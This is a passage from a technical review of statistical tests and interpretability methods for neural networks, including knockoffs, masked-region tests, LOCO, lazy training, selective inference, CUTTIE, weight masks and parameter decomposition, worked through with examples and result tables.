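These results provide little evidence about memory. The simulated outcome at each time depends only on the inputs at that time, so a network without memory could predict it equally well. The inputs also depend only weakly on the past. Each shared influence is 0.7 times a new random value plus 0.3 times the previous random value, which gives a correlation of about 0.36 between neighbouring time points and none between more distant ones. DeepLINK-T's advantage may come partly from better copies, since its autoencoder can use neighbouring time points.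 The comparison changes both networks at once, so it can't separate the two effects.

Zuo and colleagues also applied DeepLINK-T to gut bacteria from 36 infants, sampled monthly for two years. They looked for genera (groups of related species) whose abundance helped to predict that of *Bacteroides*. The data included about 50 genera, and the target rate was again 0.2. They ran the method 200 times to allow for randomness in training.

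*Parabacteroides* was selected in all 200 runs and *Epulopiscium* in 198, but the two least frequent of the top 20 genera were each selected in only 98. On average, each run selected about 15 of these 20 genera. If the method met its target exactly, roughly three selections per run would be false. A genus that appears in half the runs doesn't have a 50% probability of being relevant, because the frequency also depends on random variation in the copies and the training. The standard guarantee applies to the selections from one run, so it doesn't cover a list based on how often each genus appears.

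The results were less stable for ocean plankton, where Zuo and colleagues used 161 samples to find genera related to chlorophyll concentration. The two most frequently selected genera appeared in only 51 of the 200 runs. They support their findings with earlier biological studies, but they cannot test the error rate in either application because the true set of relevant genera is unknown.

### Newer copies and other sources of symmetry

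More recent methods change the copies, the score or both. *DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) generates copies with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data. In simulations, these copies gave higher power than copies from autoencoders while keeping the false discovery rate at the target. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) scores each weight by the strongest penalty at which it remains nonzero. One version sums these values over each variable's first-layer weights, and another also uses the later layers.

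*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) replaces the copies with a different source of symmetry. It trains two networks on separate halves of the data and calculates each network's average slope with respect to every input. Each slope for an irrelevant input is about equally likely to be positive or negative, so the two signs should disagree about half the time. The selection rule then uses large slopes with opposite signs in place of large negative differences.

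With 500 independent, normally distributed inputs, 1,000 observations and a target false discovery rate of 0.1, a network containing an LSTM had a false discovery rate of 0.07 and power of 0.64. DeepLINK had the same false discovery rate but power of 0.47. Average slopes can miss important inputs because positive and negative slopes cancel, as happens when the outcome depends on x² and x is symmetric around zero.

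Sawaya proves that the false discovery rate approaches the target or falls below it as the number of inputs grows, but the proof doesn't allow many forms of correlation between inputs. It also requires a fully connected first layer, which gives every input its own weights. The LSTM in Sawaya's experiments therefore receives learned combinations of all 500 inputs instead of reading a series one moment at a time. The proof doesn't cover an LSTM that reads a series directly or a convolutional network that applies its filters directly to pixels.

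## Testing image regions and words without reading the weights

Knockoffs can work with weights that mean little on their own, but weight-based scores need a separate pair of weights for each variable. A region of an image has no such weights in a convolutional network. Dai and colleagues therefore ignore the weights and compare predictions. They train one network on the complete images and another on the same images with the region hidden, then test whether the complete images allow better predictions.

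### Comparing losses on complete and masked images

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the mouth matters for recognizing facial expressions. The test replaces the pixels around the mouth with a constant, such as zero, in every image. Let X be a complete image, Z its masked version and Y the expression. A loss function l measures how bad each prediction is. The null hypothesis is

E[l(f\*(X), Y)] = E[l(g\*(Z), Y)]

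where f\* is the best possible predictor for complete images, g\* is the best possible predictor for masked ones, and E is the average over the population. Hiding pixels can't improve the best possible prediction, so the alternative is that the left side is smaller.

Dai and colleagues prove that this null hypothesis is true for any loss function if the mouth adds no information about the expression once the rest of the face is known. Whether the null hypothesis in turn implies that the mouth adds no information depends on the loss. Suppose a shadow in one part of an X-ray raises the probability of pneumonia from 60% to 90%, and half of the patients have the shadow. The best guess is pneumonia for every patient, with or without that part of the image, and it is right 75% of the time. A loss that only counts wrong answers is therefore the same in both cases, even though the shadow is informative.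 Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, averages 0.562 without that part of the image and 0.499 with it. For cross-entropy, the null hypothesis is equivalent to conditional independence, the definition of irrelevance used in the knockoffs method.

The basic version of the test has four steps:

1. Divide the data into n training examples and m test examples.
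2. Train one network on the complete training images and another on the masked ones.
3. For each test example, subtract the second network's loss from the first network's loss and add a small random number. Call the result Δ.
4. Calculate Λ = √m × (average of Δ) / (standard deviation of Δ). The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Λ.

With 400 test examples, an average of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, Λ is −2 and the p-value is 0.023.

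### Why the test adds noise

If the region is irrelevant, the best predictor for complete images is no better than the best one for masked images. As the training data grow, the two networks make increasingly similar predictions, and the differences between their losses shrink towards zero. The standard deviation of these differences also shrinks, which causes a problem when one network happens to be slightly better trained than the other.

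Suppose this accident gives the first network an average advantage of 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 400 test examples, the accident alone shifts Λ by −2. If the advantage and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate, their ratio stays at 0.1, so 1,600 test examples shift Λ by −4, and the extra data make a false alarm more likely. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces the shift to −0.02 with 400 examples and −0.04 with 1,600.

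A simulation by Dai and colleagues shows the same pattern. The table gives the Type I error for a target of 0.05. The two-split version evaluates each network on a different half of the test examples, so the losses don't cancel and the test needs no added noise.

| Version of the test | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split, no noise | 0.083 | 0.109 | 0.193 |
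| One split, with noise | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.061 |
| Two splits, no noise | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.047 |

Noise also hides real effects. In the earlier example with an average difference of −0.02, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would change Λ from −2 to −0.39. The researcher therefore wants to add only as much noise as the test needs to remain valid.

The number of test examples, m, also can't grow too quickly, because Λ multiplies any remaining difference in training quality by √m. If the networks' excess loss shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ), the theory requires m to grow more slowly than n^(2γ). For γ = ¼, that means more slowly than √n.

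Dai and colleagues offer two ways to choose the split. A cautious formula satisfies the condition for any γ, but the share of examples it reserves for testing shrinks as the dataset grows, from 1,000 out of 2,000 to 1,664 out of 100,000. The other method shuffles the region's values among the images to make the region irrelevant, then searches for a split and a noise level that keep the false alarm rate at 5% or less. As with Mandel and Barnett's permutation test, shuffling ignores correlations between inputs, so the false alarm rate on real data may differ.

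In simulations with 100 inputs, the shuffling method kept the Type I error between 0.043 and 0.050. In the hardest setting, where the tested group mixed relevant and irrelevant inputs, its power rose from 25% with 2,000 examples to 89% with 10,000. With the cautious formula, power rose only from 22% to 45%.

The choice of network still matters when the test doesn't read the weights, because the theory requires both networks to approach the best possible predictors. When Dai and colleagues used networks half as wide as the one that generated the data, the Type I error was 0.067 with one split and 0.140 when they combined p-values from five splits. With networks twice as wide as the one that generated the data, it stayed below 0.02.

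### Digits, faces, X-rays and film reviews

Dai and colleagues applied the test to three image collections with convolutional networks and to film reviews with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each text forwards and backwards. The image collections contain 14,251 handwritten sevens and nines, 11,709 small photographs of faces showing seven expressions, and 5,863 chest X-rays with or without pneumonia. The review data contain 50,000 positive and negative reviews. The last column shows p-values combined across several random splits of the same data.

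| Task | Hidden part | p-value, one split | p-value, repeated splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or nine | Bottom centre | 0.174 | 0.385 |
| | Bottom left | 0.329 | 1.000 |
| | Left side of the nine's loop | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Facial expression | Left eye | 0.158 | 0.603 |
| | Right eye | 0.355 | 0.143 |
| | Both eyes | 0.006 | 0.00008 |
| | Nose | 0.689 | 0.823 |
| | Mouth | 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
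| Pneumonia | Left lung | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| | Area between the lungs | 0.995 | 0.635 |
| | Right lung | 0.021 | 0.075 |
| Film review | 350 positive words | 0.029 | 0.00003 |
| | 350 negative words | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| | 350 neutral words | 0.337 | 0.129 |

The digit results are the easiest to check by eye. A nine has a closed loop where a seven has empty space, and that region has by far the smallest p-value. The lower parts of the two digits look similar, and neither region there was significant.

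These p-values are not adjusted for testing several regions on the same data. A simple correction is to multiply each by the number of regions in its task. The p-values for the mouth and the pair of eyes then stay below 0.05, but those for both lungs rise above it in the one-split column. The evidence from the X-rays is therefore weak, even though doctors have good reason to expect the lungs to matter.

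The film reviews extend the test to features without a fixed position, since a word such as "excellent" can appear anywhere. But the comparison between groups of words isn't quite fair, because the positive and negative words were the most frequent of their kind, while the neutral ones were chosen at random. The neutral words may have been less relevant partly because they were rarer.

Masking words can also leave much of the information it should remove. If the same constant replaces every positive word, a network can count the constants to infer how many positive words the review contained. The test is then less likely to detect that information. Masking a fixed image region doesn't have this problem because the mask is in the same place in every image.

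A mask can also reveal something about what it hides when the masked region varies from image to image. Dai and colleagues chose regions in small photographs of 100 kinds of object using Grad-CAM, which highlights the pixels that most influenced a network's classification. Hiding the top 5% of pixels gave a p-value of 0.31, and hiding the top 30% gave 4 × 10⁻⁸. If the highlighted pixels follow the outline of a bird, the shape of the mask may still show that the image contained a bird.

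### Why neither eye was significant alone

The results for the eyes show how a feature can seem unimportant when tested alone if it is correlated with another. Hiding one eye reduced accuracy only slightly, probably because the other eye usually shows the same expression, but hiding both removed information that the rest of the face couldn't replace.

A formula from Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, shows how large this effect can be. Let the outcome be β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ plus noise, where both inputs have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ. Leaving out X₁ raises the squared error of the best prediction by

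β₁²(1 − ρ²)σ²

If both coefficients and the variance of each input are 1 and the correlation is 0.95, leaving out either input raises the error by about 0.10. Leaving out both raises it by 3.9, about 40 times as much. A test with enough data would detect the 0.10 increase, but a researcher with a moderate sample could easily conclude that neither input matters.

Neighbouring pixels usually have strongly correlated values, so testing one pixel at a time would have little power even if each pixel had its own weights. Researchers therefore have to test groups of pixels that are large enough to contain the information but small enough to show where it is. Testing one lung at a time may have little power for the same reason, but Dai and colleagues didn't test the two lungs together.

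### What the test says about a particular network

The null hypothesis concerns f\* and g\*, the best possible predictors in the population, not either trained network. A network given complete faces may rely almost entirely on the left eye, and the test could still find the left eye irrelevant, because another network could predict just as well from the right eye.

The test takes a lot of computation because each region needs its own masked network. With one split, Dai and colleagues' procedure usually takes two or three rounds of training and evaluation, and with five splits it takes about ten. Testing each of the 784 pixels in a digit image with five splits would take nearly 8,000 rounds. The procedure also leaves fewer examples for training because it sets some aside for testing.

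### Leaving variables out and redrawing them

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, also compares predictions with and without a feature. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced it as a way to measure importance without assuming that the model is correct. The researcher trains one model with all the features, trains a second model without the feature being tested, and measures how much the error on new data increases.

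In this original form, LOCO compares the two models that the researcher has trained. If the second model predicts worse because its training went badly, that difference is still a correct LOCO result. Dai and colleagues ask whether the best possible models would differ, which is why they need noise and a limit on the number of test examples. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines LOCO using the best predictors in the population, which makes it the same difference in expected loss that Dai and colleagues use, with the sign reversed.

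LOCO could test both eyes as a pair, although Dai and colleagues also say that it is unclear how it would test several features together. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) had already noted that researchers can leave out several features at once without any conceptual difficulty.

The holdout randomization test avoids retraining altogether. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, train one network and record its error on held-out data. They then replace the feature with random values drawn from its distribution given all the other features, and record the error again. After many such replacements, the p-value is

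(1 + number of replacements with an error as low as the original or lower) / (1 + number of replacements)

If nine of 999 replacements do as well as the original data, the p-value is 0.01.

The replacement values keep the feature's relationship with the other inputs but contain no further information about the outcome. If the feature is irrelevant, the original values are another draw from the same distribution. The test therefore produces no excess of false alarms with any network, however bad, because a network that wrongly relies on an irrelevant feature does equally badly with the original values and the replacements. In Dai and colleagues' test, however, a network that was too small raised the Type I error.

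Drawing the replacements is harder for images than for tables of measurements. In a table, a researcher can estimate how one column depends on the rest. To replace the eyes in a photograph, the researcher would need a model that generates every plausible pair of eyes for a given face, with the right probabilities. Tansey and colleagues propose a correction that makes the p-values more conservative when the distribution of replacements is uncertain, but the test loses some power.

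They also cite a proof that testing conditional independence is essentially impossible without some assumption about the data. The holdout randomization test assumes a good model of the inputs, while Dai and colleagues assume that the networks learn to predict the outcome well. For images and text, the second assumption is often easier to accept, since predicting a facial expression is simpler than generating realistic eyes.

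### Adjusting all the weights a little

Replacing a region with its average value and running the trained network again takes almost no time. Gao and colleagues call this dropout, although the word more often refers to a training technique. Their method exaggerates the importance of correlated features because the network is not retrained to make better use of those that remain.

Suppose the outcome is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A trained linear model gives each input a weight of 1. Replacing X₁ with its average raises the mean squared error by 1. If the researcher instead retrains the model without X₁, the weight of X₂ rises to 1.9 to compensate, and the error rises by only 0.19. Replacing X₁ with its average therefore overstates its importance by a factor of about five compared with retraining.

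Lazy training approximates the retrained network without training it in full. It starts from the trained parameters θ and allows a small change Δθ in all of them at once. For small changes, the network's output is approximately

h(x; θ + Δθ) ≈ h(x; θ) + ∇h(x; θ) · Δθ

where ∇h contains the slope of the output with respect to each parameter. This expression is linear in Δθ, so finding the best change is a regression problem with a single solution. A penalty on the size of Δθ keeps the change small enough for the approximation to hold.

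The method uses the weights, but none of them has to belong to the hidden region. In the linear example, it would raise the weight of X₂ from 1 towards 1.9, but the penalty would keep the weight somewhat below 1.9. The estimated importance would therefore lie between the dropout and retraining values.

Gao and colleagues developed the method for numerical outcomes. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, published in July 2026, extends it to yes-or-no outcomes. The paper also proves that the method's approximation error shrinks faster than sampling error, which shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. The earlier proof showed only that it shrinks at least as fast, so the approximation error could still have distorted the p-values, even with a large dataset.

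In the main demonstration, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 50 units is trained on about 11,800 images to distinguish handwritten eights from nines. The paper divides the images into halves, quarters and 16 squares of 7 by 7 pixels. The table shows the estimated increase in loss when each method hides the bottom half, or the square where the two loops of the eight meet.

| Hidden region | Retraining | Lazy training | Dropout |
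|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 0.075 | 0.129 | 1.050 |
| Square at the join of the loops | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.12 |

Lazy training was close to retraining for the small square and 72% too high for the bottom half. Dropout was about four times too high for the square and 14 times too high for the bottom half. Hiding a larger region requires a larger change in the weights, so the approximation plausibly gets worse as the region grows.

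The square at the join had a p-value below 0.001 after correction for testing 16 squares. The results for other regions are uncertain because the paper reports them twice, with different numbers. One paragraph gives the top half an importance of 0.034 with p < 0.001, and the next gives it 0.005 with p ≈ 0.39. The two paragraphs also differ on which quarters are significant.

The final fit took about 4.5 seconds per region, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining, but choosing the penalty strength required another 30 fits. At the speed of the final fit, those would take more than two minutes, so retraining would have been faster for testing a single region with a network this small.

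In a simulation with a nonlinear outcome and ten inputs, nine of them relevant, lazy training detected each relevant input in at least 96% of datasets. Dai and colleagues' software detected each in between 2% and 85% of datasets. The false alarm rate for the irrelevant input was 4.7% with lazy training and 2.0% with Dai and colleagues' software. When the outcome depended on a weighted sum of the inputs, lazy training took about a quarter as long as their software. The irrelevant input was independent of all the others, so the simulation doesn't test the case in which false alarms are most likely.

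The theory leaves two larger doubts. First, it requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than √n/log n, which is about 12 for 11,800 images. A condition on growth doesn't set a limit for a single dataset, but the digit network has about 42,000 weights, far more than 12. Second, the p-values may be unreliable because the two best predictors are the same when a region is irrelevant, which makes the variance in the paper's formula zero. Dai and colleagues add noise to deal with this problem, but the lazy-training algorithm evaluates both networks on the same held-out examples without adding noise.

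The paper leaves convolutional networks and LSTMs to future work. The linear approximation doesn't depend on the kind of network, since every weight has a slope whether or not the network shares it. But there is no proof that the resulting p-values are valid.

### Testing a region that the network chose

In the tests described so far, the researcher chooses the region in advance. Doctors often want to know whether a region that a network has highlighted in one patient's scan is real or a product of noise. An ordinary test would be misleading, because the network has already searched the image for something unusual.

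Suppose a network compares two pixels and highlights the first if it is brighter than the second by more than 2 units. Each pixel's measured brightness is its true brightness plus normal noise with variance 1. In one image, the difference is 2.8. If the true brightnesses are equal, a difference at least this large in either direction has a probability of 0.048, so an ordinary test would call it significant. But the network highlights the first pixel only when the difference exceeds 2. If the true brightnesses are equal, 30% of the images in which it does so have a difference of at least 2.8, so the correct p-value is 0.30.

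This correction is called selective inference. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *si4onnx*, present software that applies it to trained networks. They treat an image as a list of true pixel values s plus normally distributed noise. In the software's simplest test, the null hypothesis is

average of s inside the highlighted region = average of s outside it

Two other versions compare the region with its immediate surroundings or with the same region in a reference image. In all three, the hypothesis concerns the true pixel values in one image. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the region is brighter or darker than the comparison area, but not that it helps to predict disease or that the network's classification depends on it.

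To calculate the p-value, the software varies the difference in brightness while keeping everything else about the image fixed, and finds the values for which the network highlights the same region. Convolutions and ReLU units are piecewise linear, so as the difference changes, each unit's output follows a straight line until a ReLU switches on or off. This lets the software calculate exactly where the highlighted region changes. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one among the values that leave the region unchanged. LSTM gates are curved functions, so this calculation doesn't apply to them directly.

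Katsuoka and colleagues tested three kinds of network on 500 images of pure noise, each with 256 pixels. Ordinary p-values were too small, as expected. Correcting for all 2²⁵⁶ regions that a network could have highlighted makes it almost impossible to detect anything. The selective p-values had the right distribution, and they detected real signals well in tests with an added bright square.

The paper shows brain scans from a healthy person and a patient with a tumour for each of three highlighting methods. In the healthy scans, the ordinary p-values were small and the selective ones large, so only the selective test correctly identified the highlighted regions as false detections. These single examples don't establish an error rate for real scans. The selective test's guarantee also requires normally distributed noise, with a variance and correlations that the researcher knows or can estimate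 from separate data.

### Testing groups of units inside the network

A DNA motif can occur anywhere in a sequence, so no fixed mask covers it. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, from October 2026, instead tests the internal units that respond to patterns. Its method, CUTTIE, keeps the trained network fixed and uses the units' responses as data. The conclusions apply only to this network, so they don't depend on whether another training run would produce the same filters.

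Each unit gets a score for every DNA sequence, which can be either the unit's strongest response anywhere in the sequence or its contribution to the prediction. The null hypothesis for a group of units in one layer is that their scores add no information about the outcome once the scores of all other units in that layer are known.

The test checks whether a group of units is related to the outcome beyond what the other units explain. It uses the other units' scores to predict both the outcome and each score in the group, then checks whether the errors in predicting the outcome are correlated with the errors in predicting the group's scores. This works only if the predictions are accurate enough, and it can miss relationships that don't appear as a correlation.

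Units often respond to similar or overlapping patterns, so they can hide each other's effects, as the eyes do. CUTTIE therefore arranges the units in a tree, using a separate sample to put units with strongly correlated scores on neighbouring branches. It tests the whole layer first, then tests a smaller group only if the larger group containing it is significant. The threshold for a group is 0.05 times its share of the layer's units. In a layer of 32 units, this gives 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a group of eight and about 0.0016 for a single unit. If the individual p-values are valid, the probability of any false rejection in the tree is at most 5%.

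In one version of the paper's simulation with 32 planted motifs, four pairs of informative motifs usually occur together, with a correlation of 0.9. Testing single units detected the motifs reliably only with at least 2,000 sequences. The tree identified almost every pair, or one of its members, even with 200 sequences.

Another version paired useless "shortcut" motifs with informative ones. Testing each unit without accounting for the others almost always produced at least one false rejection in large samples, while CUTTIE kept that probability close to 5%. When CUTTIE used contributions to the prediction as scores, it also selected four shortcuts in large samples. These were not false rejections under the method's definition, because the shortcuts were correlated with informative motifs that the network didn't use, so their contributions carried information that no other contribution supplied.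 A unit can therefore be significant without detecting a pattern that affects the outcome.

The paper also applies CUTTIE to a convolutional network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 types of cell. Using contributions as scores, CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units in five convolutional layers, with at most a 2.5% chance of any false rejection. Several first-layer units matched the motifs of proteins with known roles in the corresponding cells, such as GATA2 in the endoderm, an early tissue layer. The error guarantee applies to selecting the units but not to matching motifs to proteins.

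The analysis used 18,000 sequences, made up of the 1,500 for each cell type that differed most between cell types. The conclusions apply to sequences of that kind, and the analysis could miss a unit that matters mainly for DNA accessible in every cell type. The method also detects only differences between cell types, so it ignores information that affects them all equally.

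## Working backwards from a function to the weights that carry it

CUTTIE searches a trained network for units whose responses are related to an outcome. A researcher can also start with something the network does, such as recognizing airplanes or adding two numbers, and look for the weights responsible. This approach doesn't require any input feature to have its own weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) learn which weights they can remove from a network while it still performs one chosen function.

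### Learning a mask

A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight. Multiplying the weights by the mask keeps some and sets the others to zero. The method has six steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Choose one function, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply, and collect examples of that function only.
3. Give each weight wᵢ an adjustable score lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9.
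4. For each batch of examples, draw bᵢ = 1 or 0 with that probability, and run the network with bᵢwᵢ in place of wᵢ.
5. Adjust the scores to reduce the prediction error plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the scores.
6. When training ends, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

Step 5 needs a gradient, but a choice between 0 and 1 doesn't have one. The method therefore draws a continuous random number between 0 and 1, which exceeds 0.5 with the same probability that the choice would be 1. It rounds this number when it runs the network and uses the unrounded version to calculate the gradient.

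The mask contains only ones and zeros because fractions could rescale the weights and build a function that the network never learned. The penalty removes weights that the function doesn't need. To set the penalty's strength, α, Csordás and colleagues first train a mask on the whole task and raise α until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it slightly.

Some methods mask weights instead of hidden units because different computations can share a unit. In an LSTM, for example, the current input and the previous hidden state control the same gate through different weights.

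### Leaving out one class of photograph

The convolutional experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The simpler of the two main networks has four convolutional layers, an average over all positions and a dense output layer. Csordás and colleagues trained a control mask on all ten classes, then ten more masks, each without the photographs of one class. They always used the control mask in the output layer, so the missing class kept its connections there and any loss of accuracy had to come from the convolutional layers.

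Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in the simpler network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper network that classified 93% of the photographs correctly before masking. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell little. The simpler network used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Without dropout, the falls were roughly 30% to 40% smaller.

Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. Removing the weights specific to cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa.

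Csordás and colleagues conclude that the convolutional layers contain weights that are each used for only one class. However, the mask for airplanes is trained on photographs without airplanes, so any change that makes the network less likely to answer "airplane" reduces the error on them. Part of the drop in accuracy on airplanes may come from suppressing that answer rather than from losing detectors used only for airplanes.

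These weights are also tied to a class, which is a property of the output. The network applies each weight at every position, so the experiment doesn't link any of them to a pixel.

### Two sums in one LSTM

In the clearest recurrent experiment, an LSTM receives four numbers and calculates two sums, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each. The two pairs have separate inputs and outputs. The table shows the accuracy on each sum after different weights are removed. Guessing gives 1% accuracy.

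| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those in the mask for c + d | 99% | 2% |

The LSTM had learned addition twice. In another version, it received the first pair for three time steps and the second pair for the next three, so it could have used the same weights for both sums at different times. It still learned the two sums separately. Sharing weights over time therefore doesn't ensure that a network reuses a function.

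Each pair already had its own columns in the input matrices, but the separation also extended to the hidden weights. Csordás and colleagues removed only the hidden weights in the mask for a + b, keeping all the input and output weights needed for the two sums. Accuracy was then 16% on a + b and 97% on c + d.

Addition and multiplication were harder to separate when they used the same inputs and outputs. The addition mask gave 100% accuracy on addition and 3% on multiplication. But removing the weights in that mask reduced multiplication to 6%, so multiplication needed many of them too. The overlap between two functions depended more on whether they shared inputs and outputs than on how similar they were. The readings at 3 a.m. and 4 a.m. enter an LSTM through the same input variable, so their effects would probably be hard to separate with a mask.

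A third experiment used an LSTM that translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of moves. After training the network on all kinds of command, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on examples that never combined "jump" with other words. The mask removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the jump move, and the network then did much worse on those combinations. They conclude that the network had learned separate patterns for particular combinations instead of one reusable rule.

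### Weights in use and weights that are sufficient

A mask can leave out weights that the network uses. Suppose two hidden units both equal 1 for airplanes and 0 for everything else, and the network answers "airplane" when their sum exceeds 0.5. The network adds both units, but either one is enough, so the penalty favours removing the other.

The masks were at least repeatable. Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for each of 100 combinations of a convolutional network and a pair of classes. On average, 93% of the weights that appeared in either mask appeared in both. This rules out large random differences between masks, but the penalty could still have selected the same sufficient set each time and left out the same redundant weights.

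The two-sums experiment shows that this concern is real. Removing the hidden weights for one sum nearly destroyed performance on that sum when the input and output layers were also masked, but accuracy stayed around 90% on both sums when those layers were left whole. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each solve the problem.

Redundancy can also make the method fail outright. In early experiments with the command-translating LSTM, the input for each word was a long list of numbers, which gave the network many interchangeable sets of input weights. No single weight was needed often enough to keep its probability above 0.5, so the final step deleted the whole input layer. Shortening the list to 16 numbers solved the problem.

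Masking could also create a function instead of finding one, since earlier researchers had obtained useful predictions by masking networks with random, untrained weights. To check, Csordás and colleagues masked only the early or only the late layers of their trained networks. If masking had changed the computation, the masked layers should have worked badly with the untouched ones, but accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was on the two-sums task, where a very large fully connected network may have combined several redundant routes.

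### Writing the weights as a sum

Masks also assume that a single weight is a meaningful unit. The one-step memory shows the difficulty, because its recurrent matrix has one nonzero weight in one set of coordinates and four in another. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose a different unit. They put all of a network's weights into one long list θ and write it as a sum:

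θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component P has an entry for every weight in the network. For example, the weights (3, 1, 2) could be the sum of two components, (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 2). The first weight is then split into 1 and 2, whereas a mask can only keep or remove the whole weight.

A list of numbers can be split in endless ways, so Braun and colleagues set three aims:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's actual weights. Without this, a method could invent a different network with the same outputs.
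- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the output for any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as few layers and directions as possible. Without this, the whole network could count as one component.

A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind apart from zero, is a column of numbers u multiplied by a row of numbers v. It measures how closely its input matches v and outputs u scaled by that amount. A matrix of higher rank is a sum of several rank-one matrices.

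Attribution-based parameter decomposition, published in January 2025, pursues these aims by repeating four steps:

1. Adjust the components to bring their sum closer to the network's weights.
2. For each input, use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
3. Add up only the k components with the largest estimates, run the resulting network on the same input, and adjust those components to bring its output closer to the original.
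4. Penalize the active components for having high rank.

The method takes a lot of compute and memory because every component is as large as the network. The researcher must also choose k, the average number of active components per input, without knowing how many the network uses. Gradients describe only small changes, so estimates based on them can be wrong about the effect of removing a component completely.

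### Five inputs in two dimensions

To test the method, Braun and colleagues used a small network whose mechanisms are known. It compresses five inputs into two hidden values and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns, one for each input. Most inputs are zero in any given example, which makes the compression possible.

The columns of W can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If each has length 1.2 and only the first input is active, with a value of 1, then WᵀWx is about (1.44, 0.44, −1.16, −1.16, 0.44). Adding a bias of −0.44 to each entry and applying ReLU gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Only the first column was needed for this input, so the true components are the five columns.

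A zero restriction would test these same groups of weights in a fully connected network. The decomposition method recovered them without being set up to group weights by input, although the recovered columns were only about 90% as long as the real ones. This is a useful check, but every input in this network has its own column by design, so the experiment doesn't show what the method would find where weight sharing has removed that correspondence.

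### Removing components at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replace the attributions with random removals. Their method, from June 2025, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces called subcomponents. There can be more of these than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. For each input, use a small additional network to predict the importance g of every subcomponent, from 0 to 1.
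3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount.
4. Run the network with these altered weights and compare its output with the original.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance predictions to reduce this difference, the gap between the subcomponents' sum and the real weights, and a penalty on the importance values.

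The researcher no longer has to choose k. The method is also stricter than a mask. With a mask, the network only has to work without all the removed weights at once, while here the output should stay the same under any partial removal of the unimportant subcomponents. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

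This standard doesn't fully solve redundancy. In the example with two airplane units, the method could still classify one unit as important and the other as unimportant, because reducing the second by any amount doesn't change the answer as long as the first stays on.

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 subcomponents for the network with five inputs. Five matched the columns of W almost exactly, with lengths averaging 99.3% of the columns' lengths, and the other 15 were close to zero.

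They then inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which passes the hidden values on unchanged. The method correctly used two subcomponents for it. But any two perpendicular directions can form an identity matrix, so only the sum of the two subcomponents has a fixed meaning. Testing one of them alone would have the same problem as testing one weight in a linear recurrent network.

The two decomposition methods also gave different results on another toy network, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 hidden units. Both split its input weights into 100 components, one per function. The attribution-based method split the output weights the same way, while the stochastic method grouped them into a single component of rank 50.

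Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was wrong because of a poorly chosen k. But they did not know the right answer in advance, and their own method also produced about one piece per function when they made the importance penalty too strong. So even in a toy network, the natural unit can depend on the method's settings.

### From toy networks to a language model

Later work applies these methods to transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its attention layers move information between positions in the text. Like convolutional and recurrent networks, a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

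Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, deal with this by scoring importance separately at each position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" is probably more important for predicting what follows "manager". The original importance predictor could give both occurrences the same score, so Christensen and Smith let it use the surrounding words.

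They tested this on a two-layer transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of a special token and repeats the token that followed it. Five of its six attention matrices needed just one subcomponent each, and the sixth needed 11. The subcomponents were active almost only at the positions the task requires. The importance scores indicated these positions, while the subcomponents themselves described operations such as finding the previous token.

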